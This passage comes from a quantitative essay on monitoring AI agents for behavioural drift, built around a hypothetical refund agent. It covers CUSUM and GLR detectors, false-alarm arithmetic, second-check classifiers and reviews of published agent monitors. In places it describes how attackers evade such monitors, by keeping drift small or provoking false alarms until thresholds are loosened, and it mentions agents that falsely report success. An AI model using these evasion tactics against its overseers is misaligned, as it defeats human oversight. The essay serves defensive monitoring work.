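which is positive when the call is more probable under the drifted mix. For the refund agent, a look-up contributes $\ln(0.60/0.70) = -0.154$, a refund $\ln(0.25/0.20) = +0.223$ and an email $\ln(0.15/0.10) = +0.405$.

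Calls from the drifted agent contribute on average

$$D(q\|p) = 0.60(-0.154) + 0.25(0.223) + 0.15(0.405) \approx 0.024.$$

This average is the KL divergence of the drifted behaviour from the baseline, in nats per call. Calls from the healthy agent contribute about −0.023 on average. A running total therefore tends to fall while the agent is healthy and rise once it has drifted.

A plain running total would react very slowly after a long healthy period. After 10,000 healthy calls it would be near −227, and the drifted agent would need more than 9,000 calls to bring it back to zero. Page's method instead totals the contributions from whichever starting call makes the strongest case for drift:

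$$W_n = \max_{1 \le k \le n+1} \sum_{i=k}^{n} s(x_i),$$

where the sum is zero if $k = n+1$. There is no need to try every starting call each time. The best starting call either stays the same when a new call arrives or moves to the present, which gives the update rule

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + s(x_n)\bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. Here are eight calls worked by hand:

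| Call | Tool | $s(x)$ | $W$ after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look-up | −0.154 | 0 |
| 2 | Refund | +0.223 | 0.223 |
| 3 | Email | +0.405 | 0.629 |
| 4 | Look-up | −0.154 | 0.474 |
| 5 | Look-up | −0.154 | 0.320 |
| 6 | Look-up | −0.154 | 0.166 |
| 7 | Look-up | −0.154 | 0.012 |
| 8 | Look-up | −0.154 | 0 |

The refund and the email raise the score, and five look-ups cancel the increase. With a threshold of 5.45, an agent that only sent emails would trigger an alarm after 14 calls, while the 60/25/15 drift would typically take a couple of hundred. *Change Detection Algorithms* interprets CUSUM as a window whose length adjusts to the data, since only calls made after the score was last zero affect it. The operator can also use that point to estimate when the drift began and decide which calls to review.

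### Time between false alarms and detection delay

Raising $h$ makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The mean time between false alarms, $\gamma$, is the average number of healthy calls before the detector raises an alarm. The refund agent makes 10,000 calls a day, so a $\gamma$ of 10,000 means about one false alarm a day. The intervals vary a lot, and roughly one in ten would end within 1,000 calls. Veeravalli and Banerjee call $1/\gamma$ the "false alarm rate", which is a rate per observation, not the share of healthy sessions that a detector flags.

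Detection delay is the number of calls between the start of the drift and the alarm. It depends partly on the value of $W$ when the drift starts, which may already be above zero. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, removed this dependence by using the worst case, which is the average delay for the least favourable starting time and the least favourable history before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a drift that starts when $W$ is zero, so an operator can measure it by simulating an agent that has drifted from its first call.

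Lorden's result is that, for large $\gamma$, the smallest worst-case delay that any detector can achieve is approximately

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(q\|p)},$$

and that CUSUM achieves it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, retrace the argument. Suppose the operator starts a new test at every call, and each test adds up the contributions from that call onwards. The chance that healthy behaviour ever takes a given test's total to $h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. Lorden showed that the first alarm from the whole collection then takes at least $e^h$ healthy calls on average, so a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is high enough. After a drift, the total rises by $D(q\|p)$ per call and reaches that threshold in about $\ln\gamma/D(q\|p)$ calls. Running CUSUM is equivalent to running all these tests, because $W$ is the largest of their totals (or zero, if they are all negative). Lorden needed a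 separate and harder proof to show that no other detector could be faster.

Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal, not just in the limit. If the operator sets the threshold $h$ so that the mean time between false alarms is exactly $\gamma$, no detector with a mean time of at least $\gamma$ has a shorter worst-case delay. The proof assumes independent observations and known distributions $p$ and $q$.

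### The delay for the refund agent

With $\gamma$ at 10,000 calls, the approximate delay is $9.21/0.0241$, or about 380 calls, which the agent makes in 55 minutes. With $\gamma$ at 1,000,000 calls, about one false alarm every hundred days, the delay is $13.8/0.0241$, or about 570 calls. By this formula, making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay by only 50%.

These are large-$\gamma$ approximations, and here they overstate the delay considerably. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study a finer pair of approximations:

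$$\gamma \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{D(p\|q)}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{e^{-h} + h - 1}{D(q\|p)}.$$

For the refund agent, $D(p\|q)$ is about 0.0227. A threshold of 5.45 then gives a $\gamma$ of 10,000 calls and a delay of about 185, while a threshold of 10.03 gives a $\gamma$ of 1,000,000 and a delay of about 375. The higher threshold makes false alarms a hundred times rarer but only roughly doubles the delay. If the retailer instead sets $h = \ln 10{,}000 = 9.21$, it gets a $\gamma$ of roughly 440,000 calls, far more than the 10,000 it wanted, and a delay of about 340.

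The finer formulas leave out the amount by which $W$ jumps past the threshold on the last call. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) uses versions that are exact because its signal varies continuously and so never jumps past the threshold. For an agent making separate calls, the threshold is best found by simulation. At $\gamma = 14{,}000$, the value used in the window comparison, the finer formulas give CUSUM a delay of about 200 calls, compared with 265 for the best of the three windows.

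Smaller drifts take disproportionately longer to detect. If the mix moved only half as far, to 65/22.5/12.5, the KL divergence would fall to about 0.0062, and by Lorden's approximation detection would take nearly 1,500 calls instead of 380. An attacker who knows this can keep the drift small to delay detection.

### Calls that depend on one another

The refund agent's calls are not independent, because an email tends to follow a refund and the calls from one complaint arrive together. In the earlier example, delivery queries had a 90/0/10 mix and complaints a 50/40/10 mix. While a healthy agent works through complaints, $W$ rises by an average of 0.053 per call, more than twice as fast as for the drifted agent. At a threshold of 5.45, about 100 complaint calls in a row would trigger an alarm. Those calls would come from only 20 sessions, and one badly packed delivery van could cause that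 many complaints.

One remedy is to replace $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ with the probability of each call given the calls before it. A refund with no look-up before it would then contribute much more than a refund straight after a look-up. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a result by Lai that, under certain conditions, this generalised CUSUM also achieves the best possible delay for large $\gamma$. The long-run average contribution per call replaces the KL divergence in Lorden's formula.

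Modelling how each call depends on the one before takes many more probabilities than modelling the overall mix of calls. With three tools, the operator needs two probabilities for the mix (the third follows from them) and six for the dependence. With 30 tools, the numbers are 29 and 870. The operator needs such a model for the drifted behaviour as well as for the baseline. A language model's next call can depend on everything in its context, so any table of these probabilities will leave something out.

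Alternatively, the retailer can keep the simple score and calibrate the threshold on whole sessions. It draws recorded healthy sessions at random, joins them into long streams, runs CUSUM on each stream and adjusts $h$ until the average time to an alarm matches the target $\gamma$. Because each session stays intact, the threshold accounts for dependence between calls in the same session.

This method requires many sessions, though no model of the dependence. A $\gamma$ of 1,000,000 calls corresponds to 200,000 sessions, and the retailer recorded 28,000 in two weeks. Each artificial stream would reuse sessions several times, and none would contain a rare kind of healthy session that didn't occur in those two weeks. Shuffling sessions also breaks up runs of complaints. The retailer could shuffle whole days to preserve them, but it has only 14 days. With either unit, a threshold that allows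 for clustering will usually be higher, so detection will be slower.

### Drift that nobody predicted

CUSUM's optimality also depends on guessing $q$ correctly. Suppose the retailer has tuned its detector to the 60/25/15 mix, and an attacker uses the agent to look up 200 customers' orders. Each look-up lowers $W$ by 0.154 until it reaches zero, where it stays for the rest of the theft. A wrong guess does less damage if it is roughly in the right direction. Under the product-recall mix of 58/32/10, $W$ rises by an average of 0.0225 per call, compared with 0.041 for a detector tuned to that mix, so the alarm takes nearly twice as long at the same threshold.

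*Change Detection Algorithms* gives three ways to choose the size of change to design for: the smallest that matters, the most likely, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. An operator can also run several CUSUMs in parallel, each tuned to a different drift. More detectors produce more false alarms, so the operator has to raise each threshold. With ten detectors, adding $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to each threshold roughly restores the original $\gamma$. For the 60/25/15 drift, that adds about 95 calls to the delay. A related method, the mixture test, averages the likelihood ratio over many possible drifts, with weights the operator chooses.

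The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, does not need a list of possible drifts. For each call at which drift could have started, the detector finds the distribution that best fits the calls since then. With a fixed set of tools, that distribution is the observed mix of calls, $\hat q$, and the score for $m$ calls is $m\,D(\hat q\|p)$. The detector uses the highest score over all starting calls. It would easily detect the 200 look-ups, which score $200\ln(1/0.7)$, or about 71.

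But a flexible fit also finds patterns in noise. Four emails in a row score $4\ln(1/0.1) = 9.21$, exactly the threshold $\ln 10{,}000$. If calls were independent, a healthy agent would produce four emails in a row about once every 11,000 calls, so this one pattern would account for nearly all the false alarms that a $\gamma$ of 10,000 allows. The operator therefore has to raise the threshold or ignore very short runs.

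GLR also lacks CUSUM's simple update rule. In its basic form, the detector has to store the agent's history and search it again after every call. Lai's version considers only drift that began within a recent window of calls, which limits the work but again requires choosing a window length. The window has to be long enough for the smallest drift of interest to accumulate a convincing score. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a method by Lorden and Pollak that needs less computation. It estimates the drifted distribution from earlier calls and uses that estimate to score the next one.

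For large $\gamma$, GLR can match the delay in Lorden's formula even when the drift isn't known in advance, at least for the standard families of distributions that Lorden studied. At the moderate $\gamma$ an operator might use, the extra search still adds delay. For an agent with a few tools, I expect the best compromise is to run a few CUSUMs for known dangers and a windowed GLR for everything else.

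### A baseline that is only an estimate

The retailer does not know the healthy mix exactly either. Suppose it believes the mix is 70/20/10 when it is really 65/22.5/12.5. A healthy call then adds almost zero to $W$ on average, so $W$ no longer tends to fall between chance rises. With a threshold of 5.45, the mean time between false alarms drops from 10,000 calls to roughly 600, or from one false alarm a day to more than 15.

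A baseline built from 20 sessions could easily be off by five percentage points, because the look-up share in its 100 calls has a standard error of 4.6 points. With 28,000 sessions, the sampling error is negligible. However, a change in what customers ask for could still move the true mix of calls by five points, no matter how much data the retailer had already collected.

Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, notes that most research fixes the frequency of false alarms for one given baseline and minimises the delay in detecting drift. Mei instead fixes the delay for one given drift and makes false alarms as rare as possible. This suits an operator who knows how quickly they must catch a particular kind of harm but is less sure what normal behaviour looks like.

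The operator can also specify a range of possible baselines instead of a single one. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows that, under certain conditions, the operator can then run an ordinary CUSUM on the least favourable pair of distributions, which here are the drifted mix and the healthy mix that most resembles it. The update rule stays as simple, but the delay grows. If the retailer allows for healthy mixes between 70/20/10 and 65/22.5/12.5, the KL divergence from the nearest one to the 60/25/15 drift is only about 0.0057. At a $\gamma$ of 10,000 calls, Lorden's approximation then gives a delay of about 1,600 calls instead of 380, or nearly four hours instead of one.

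## How many healthy agents would be halted?

When harm is rare, most halts can be mistakes even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the retailer's detector had the same error rates as one published detector, it would halt more than a hundred healthy sessions for every harmful one.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose an agent handles $N$ sessions and a share $\pi$ of them, the base rate, are harmful. With a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the detector flags $N\pi d$ harmful sessions and $N(1-\pi)f$ healthy ones. Precision is the harmful share of those flags. $N$ cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule:

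$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Dividing the harmful flags by the healthy ones gives the same rule in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds of harm after a flag} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports a monitor that caught 94.7% of harmful agent sessions and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Suppose the retailer's detector did as well, and one in 1,000 of the refund agent's 2,000 daily sessions were harmful. Each day, the detector would flag about 1.9 of the two harmful sessions and 236 of the 1,998 healthy ones, so about 0.8% of the flagged sessions would be harmful. In the original test, the same error rates meant that 90% of flagged sessions were harmful, because more than half of all the sessions were.

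The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, less than a hundredth of the published figure, for half of the retailer's halts to be correct. Catching more harmful sessions would hardly help, because a detector that caught all of them would make two correct halts a day instead of 1.9.

To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.095%, the retailer would need to see about 3,150 healthy sessions without a false alarm. The refund agent handles that many sessions in less than two days, but about three of them would probably be harmful, so someone would have to examine every flag to tell whether it was a false alarm. An agent that runs once a week would take 60 years to complete that many sessions.

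### The same problem in intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagines a small installation that each day logs 1,000,000 audit records and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten. Two of those events are intrusive, a base rate of 0.002%.

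If a detector catches both of the day's intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 66%. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision falls only to 58%. But if the detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms. All the anomaly detectors in Axelsson's review had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

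This argument applies to events judged one at a time, but drift can last. Axelsson acknowledged that an intruder with a stolen identity might leave traces in many events. If an attacker took over the refund agent itself, most of its sessions might be harmful. Suppose the chance of a takeover was one in 1,000 before any flags. If sessions were independent, each flag would multiply the odds by eight, and four in a row would raise the probability to about 80%.

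That calculation is too optimistic for a detector that runs all day. A healthy agent with an 11.8% false-alarm rate would produce four flags in a row about once every three days because it has so many sessions. Such runs would be more frequent during a product recall. Waiting for more evidence is still often better than acting on one flag, although the agent may do harm in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly argues that responding to every signal is too costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so it analyses "waiting-time policies" instead.

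### How rare is harm?

A detector's precision means little without the assumed base rate. The table keeps the 94.7% and 11.8% error rates and changes only the share of the refund agent's sessions that are harmful.

| Base rate | Correct halts a day | False halts a day | Precision | False halts per correct halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 189 | 212 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 19 | 234 | 7.5% | 12 |
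| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 | 236 | 0.8% | 124 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19 | 236 | 0.08% | 1,246 |

Research on AI monitors often assumes that harm is fairly common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict an agent's misconduct from its early steps, uses a base rate of 8%. That is roughly the share of requests to deployed chatbots that are malicious, and the paper notes that it is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. *StepShield* (2026) reports that its best detector catches 95.4% of rogue sessions and flags 5.6% of others. The paper calculates that 60% of flagged sessions would be rogue at a base rate of 8.1%, which it calls realistic. If one session in 1,000 were rogue, only 1.7% of flagged sessions would be.

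Some faults are that common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that wrongly report success. When it flags a tenth of all sessions, it finds 72% of these cases and half of its flags are correct, which implies that about 7% of the sessions contain the fault. The paper still recommends using the detector only to choose which sessions people should review.

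Serious misconduct appears to be much rarer, at least inside one AI company. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions run by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these alerts came during deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the highest severity level. The count leaves out anything the monitor missed, and a refund agent that takes messages from the public probably faces more attackers than OpenAI's coding agents do.

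### When a halt is worth its cost

Low precision doesn't necessarily make halting a bad decision, because a missed theft can cost far more than a delayed refund. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged session is harmful, $L$ the loss that a halt would prevent and $C$ the cost of a false halt. Halting pays on average when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{L}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

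With a base rate of one in 1,000, the right-hand side of the second inequality is about 124. Halting every flagged session is therefore worthwhile only if preventing one harm outweighs about 124 false halts. If a false halt costs the retailer $5 in staff time and lost goodwill, a correct halt has to prevent a loss of more than about $620. A halt that prevented the full loss from a $4,000 theft would meet that threshold, but one that prevented an undeserved $40 refund would not.

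A false halt is much more disruptive if it stops the whole agent. If a person took an hour to restore the refund agent after each flag, the agent would run for about six minutes before the next flag and spend more than 90% of its time offline.

The figure of 124 compares halting every flagged session with halting none. The retailer could also raise the threshold. If a higher threshold reduced the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 60%, it would produce 20 false halts and 1.2 correct ones a day. If preventing one harm is worth 200 false halts, the original threshold has a net daily benefit equal to avoiding 143 false halts, compared with 220 for the higher threshold. The original threshold produces 0.7 more correct halts a day but 216 more false ones, which is more than 300 false halts for each extra correct one. At the best threshold, halting a session that only just crosses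 it has an expected benefit equal to its expected harm.

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, apply this trade-off to an attacker who knows the threshold and chooses when to strike. Over $T$ time steps with threshold $\eta$, the operator's loss is

$$C \cdot FP(\eta) \cdot T + \sum_{k=k_a}^{k_a+\delta(\eta)} D(k).$$

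The first term is the cost of investigating false alarms, where $FP(\eta)$ is the false-alarm rate per time step. The second adds up the damage $D(k)$ from the start of the attack at $k_a$ until its detection $\delta(\eta)$ steps later. The formula has no base rate because it assumes that one attack will come at the worst possible time.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated attacks on a water network, which do more damage when demand is high, and found that a threshold that changed over time outperformed a fixed one. The operator lowers the threshold when an attack would do the most damage and raises it at other times. The retailer could similarly use a lower threshold for agents that can approve larger refunds.

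Default scoring can be a poor match for the job. The framework that Marín and Chaudhary propose learns its thresholds from a points system. A correct block earns 1.5 points and a correct pass earns 0.5, while a miss loses 1 and a false block loses 2. They present this as a cautious choice that accepts false alarms to avoid safety violations, but the scoring gives one prevented harm the same weight as one false halt. Blocking a harmful action scores 2.5 points more than letting it through, and blocking a healthy one scores 2.5 points less. Blocking therefore has the higher expected score only when the action is more likely than not to be harmful.

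### More features and more agents

Extra features add false alarms, just as extra CUSUMs do. If the retailer monitors ten independent features and each flags 1% of healthy sessions, about 9.6% of healthy sessions will trigger at least one flag, which means 191 false halts a day instead of 20.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features, so each of the ten could flag only 0.1% of healthy sessions. This keeps the combined rate at or below 1% even if the features are related. Šidák's correction allows each feature a slightly higher rate, $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/K}$ for $K$ features and a combined rate of $\alpha$, but assumes the features are independent. Marín and Chaudhary use Bonferroni to split a 1% limit between two channels, transaction outcomes and tool calls.

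Both corrections make individual features less sensitive. If a feature's scores follow a normal distribution, reducing its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% moves its threshold from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. A drift that raised the average score by three standard deviations would then trigger the feature 46% of the time instead of 75%. This loss of sensitivity is a good reason to leave out features that have no plausible connection to harm.

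False alarms also add up across a fleet. If each refund agent raises one about every 100 days, 500 such agents will raise about five a day. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) lists correcting for running many tests at once as one of the three main challenges of monitoring multiple data streams.

An operator might instead want to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged agents that haven't drifted. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that no detector with a finite mean time between false alarms can guarantee such a limit if the operator is free to choose when to act. If no agent has drifted and the operator acts on the first alarm, every flagged agent is healthy, so the false discovery rate is 100%, however long the alarm took to arrive.

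Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the error by the expected monitoring time. One of their procedures gives each of $K$ agents an evidence score and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$ highest scores are all at least $K/(\alpha k)$, where $\alpha$ is the error allowed per time step. It flags those $k$ agents. With 100 agents and $\alpha = 1/10{,}000$, a single drifting agent needs a score of 1,000,000 to be flagged, while five drifting together need 200,000 each.

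On CUSUM's logarithmic scale, those scores are 13.8 and 12.2, compared with 9.2 for an agent monitored alone. By Lorden's approximation, a single drifting agent would take about 50% longer to detect. The required score is lower when agents drift simultaneously. This could cause trouble after a model update, when every agent may drift at once, because the procedure limits how many flagged agents have not drifted but doesn't limit how many have drifted harmlessly.

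### A second check before revocation

A second check, like the language model in Google's detector, can dismiss some false alarms before they lead to a halt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a system that screens a coding agent's tool calls. The system judges whether the user authorised an action, not whether behaviour has drifted, but the arithmetic is the same. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 calls in which an agent had really overstepped. A second stage then reasoned about the flagged calls, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. It dismissed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct flags.

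If the retailer had a second, equally effective check, false halts would fall from 236 a day to about 11, and correct halts from 1.9 to 1.7. Precision would rise from 0.8% to 13%. Halting agents would then be worthwhile if preventing one harm justified at least about seven false halts, down from 124.

A second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a second detector wrongly flags 5% of healthy sessions and catches 90% of harmful ones. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, about 12 false halts a day remain. But if both detectors misread complaints about a product recall, the second might confirm 40% of the first one's false alarms. There would then be 94 false halts a day and precision would be below 2%, even though the second detector's overall false-alarm rate was still 5%. The retailer has to test the second detector on sessions that the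 first has flagged, because the two separate error rates aren't enough to calculate how often both detectors make the same mistake.

Anthropic's two stages read the same input and differ only in their final instruction, so they probably share some mistakes. The 0.4% figure includes these shared mistakes because it measures the two stages together. For the retailer, a check that used different information, such as whether the warehouse had received the returned goods, would be less likely to repeat the drift detector's errors.

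People can be unreliable as a second check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. The experimenters replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

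Anthropic was promoting its own classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own systems. Someone who investigates alarms may also look harder than someone who clicks through routine requests. But the retailer's reviewer would have a similarly monotonous job, checking 238 flags a day to find about two real cases. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the real cases would stop one harmful session every four days.

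Another approach is to make false halts less disruptive. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. The system turns to a person only after three consecutive blocks or 20 in a session, and ends the process if nobody is available. This matters for long tasks because, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, about a third of healthy 100-call sessions would contain at least one false block. Ending each of those sessions would make the agent very frustrating to use.

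A count of blocks doesn't show how many were justified. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call would be enough to produce that 10% if sessions averaged about 26 checked calls.

### Halts provoked on purpose

Someone who wants to disrupt a service can try to trigger its safeguards. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates attacks that make a language model's safety filter reject legitimate requests, either with specially written text or by corrupting the data used to fine-tune a model. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in the first method, the attacker inserts the text into a template that the victim's software adds to every request. The victim unknowingly submits the text each time, and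 the filter keeps blocking harmless requests.

Disrupting the refund agent could be easier still, because anyone can send it a message. In the earlier CUSUM example, 14 emails in a row were enough to raise an alarm. A customer might cause such a run by repeatedly asking for another copy of a receipt. If each alarm stopped the agent for an hour, about two dozen such sessions a day would keep it offline. The false-alarm rate from past sessions doesn't measure this risk, because those customers weren't trying to set off the detector.

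The retailer could halt only the session responsible, or cap how much any one customer can add to the agent's drift score. Neither measure would stop an attacker with many accounts from shifting the agent's overall mix of calls. A cap could also hide an attack within one session, such as the theft of 200 customers' order details, unless the retailer kept a per-session baseline.

An attacker can also provoke halts to prepare for a real attack. Axelsson repeats advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. If the retailer raises its threshold after a week of false halts, the attacker can do more without crossing it. Marín and Chaudhary's automatic controller avoids this because it can only tighten its thresholds, and a person has to approve any loosening. But an attacker could exploit that rule too, because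 each provoked alarm might make the agent easier to halt next time.

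## How well have drift detectors worked on AI agents?

Researchers have tested several detectors on recorded agent sessions, and some caught more than 95% of the harmful ones. Most of these detectors don't strictly measure drift, because they learned from labelled examples of harm instead of from healthy behaviour alone. The test sessions were mostly artificial, and good results may not carry over to other agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found that detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another.

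### Detectors that learned from healthy runs

*TraceAegis* comes closest to a baseline that an operator could build. The system uses recorded normal runs to infer the order in which tools are called, and splits each run into short sequences. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For example, if a clinic agent sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run can pass the check on tool order but fail a second check on meaning.

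To test TraceAegis, the researchers built a clinic agent and a company purchasing agent, and collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. Results depended heavily on the language model inside the system. In the clinic test, it caught 96% of abnormal runs with DeepSeek-V3 and 93% with Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates, but its other figures imply about 3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with Gemma.

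The researchers also asked each language model to judge the runs without using the learned rules. GPT-OSS-120B alone caught 78% of abnormal clinic runs and wrongly flagged about 2% of normal ones. With the rules, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged about 8%. If one in 1,000 of the refund agent's sessions were harmful, adding the rules would cause roughly 290 more false halts for each extra correct one.

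TraceAegis was also tested inside a technology company, where staff posing as attackers altered the runs of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The system caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. The paper calls this an accuracy of 94.3%, but it is a detection rate, since it leaves out false alarms on normal runs. The agent followed a fixed five-stage workflow, which made changes in the order of steps easy to notice. Such rules would be much harder to write for a coding agent that takes different steps in every task.

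*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared a classifier trained on labelled failures with a method that draws a boundary around normal examples. The two datasets contained 4,275 and 894 sessions from systems of several cooperating agents, with failures such as endless cycles and missing details. The classifier reached up to 98% accuracy, and the boundary method up to 96%.

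Accuracy counts correct passes as well as correct halts, so it means little without the share of sessions that failed. If 4% had failed, a detector that never flagged anything would also have been 96% accurate. Losing two points of accuracy to avoid labelling failures may therefore be a worse trade than it appears.

Comparing an agent's run with successful runs is a poor way to detect omissions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies a detector that makes this comparison at each step, and notes that an omission barely changes the structure of a run. If the refund agent sent its usual email but forgot to mention a fee, it would still make the same calls in the same order.

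### Detectors that learned from labelled harm

SafetyDrift, the monitor that Dhodapkar and Pishori built, estimates how close an agent is to a violation. After each step, it records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether anyone could undo its actions. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A Markov model, in which the next level depends only on the current one, then gives the chance of a violation soon. If $P$ is the table of probabilities for moving between levels, the chance of going from level $i$ to a violation within $h$ steps is

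$$[P^h]_{i,\text{violated}}.$$

For example, an agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation on its next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 74% chance of staying at mild. An agent at elevated has a 7% chance of a violation on its next step. For an agent starting at mild, the chance of a violation within two steps is therefore $0.13 + 0.74 \times 0.13 + 0.13 \times 0.07$, or about 24%. Within five steps it is about 46%. The monitor keeps a separate table of these probabilities for each type of task and flags the session when the chance of a violation passes a threshold.

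The data came from 357 sessions in which Claude Sonnet worked on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted the tables to 285 of these sessions and tested the monitor on the other 72. It caught 36 of 38 violations (95%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and flagged 4 of 34 safe sessions (12%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of violations and flagged 38% of safe sessions. When shown the three most recent actions, it caught 58% of violations and flagged 47% of safe sessions.

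With so few test sessions, the true rates could be quite different from the measured ones. The 95% confidence intervals are 83% to 99% for the detection rate and 5% to 27% for the false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate in that range would mean 100 to 540 false halts a day for the refund agent.

It's also unclear how much the monitor learned about behaviour rather than types of task. Agents committed violations in all 100 communication sessions and 80 of the 100 data-handling sessions, but in only 6 of the 157 sessions on system administration and debugging. The researchers tried to preserve these proportions in the test set. If they succeeded, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling session, whatever the agent did, would also have caught 36 of 38 violations and flagged 4 of 34 safe sessions.

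The labels are also crude. An agent's behaviour is labelled a violation if it reads sensitive data and then irreversibly sends something over the network, even if the message contains none of that data. If order records counted as sensitive, the refund agent's behaviour would be labelled a violation whenever it looked up an order and then emailed the customer.

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small neural network to find the step where a planted instruction reached an agent and the later steps that served the attacker. The network learned from AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 artificial sessions with a label for every step. Despite its name, DriftNet has no baseline of the agent's own behaviour.

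On tasks absent from its training data, DriftNet caught 763 of 775 hijacked sessions. It flagged 8 of 525 ordinary sessions, 6 of 204 harmless sessions that resembled attacks, and none of the 218 sessions in which the agent resisted the planted instruction. A simple classifier that used six surface features, such as the number of outside recipients, caught 449 of the hijacked sessions and flagged 47 of the ordinary ones. DriftNet also identified the exact point of entry in 98.7% of hijacked sessions, which would help an operator decide which actions to reverse.

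*TrajAD* trained a small language model to detect an agent's own mistakes. Its dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. Each faulty run was made by copying a successful one, inserting an error and having a language model continue from there. A tenth of all the runs were held back for testing. Training raised the detector's detection rate from 69% to 82.5%, and its precision after training was 82.9%.

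An agent that relies on TrajAD to find the faulty step could often restart from the wrong place. The trained model identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 54% of cases, up from 6% before training. On a type of task missing from the training data, it detected faults about as well but located and described them this accurately only 38% of the time.

A detector trained mostly on attacks can flag harmless records too. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) trained a language model on 80,851 examples, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks, and tested it on 30 records in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for software logs. The model caught 9 of 15 malicious records but also flagged 10 of 15 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 66.7%. It labelled the other 11 records "suspicious", including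 the remaining five harmless ones, so it cleared none of the harmless records.

Among other mistakes, the model flagged data theft when an agent queried a database, created a report and emailed it. The model had answered 74% of the questions correctly in a multiple-choice security test, but its training had included too few examples of ordinary work. Rewriting the prompt did not fix the problem.

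### Metadata, content and memorised tasks

An operator may prefer to store only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, to protect customers' privacy. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, by Sultan Zavrak, measured how much this weakens detection. Zavrak trained classifiers on 605 healthy and 3,797 attacked sessions. Some classifiers used only metadata, and others used the content of the arguments and responses.

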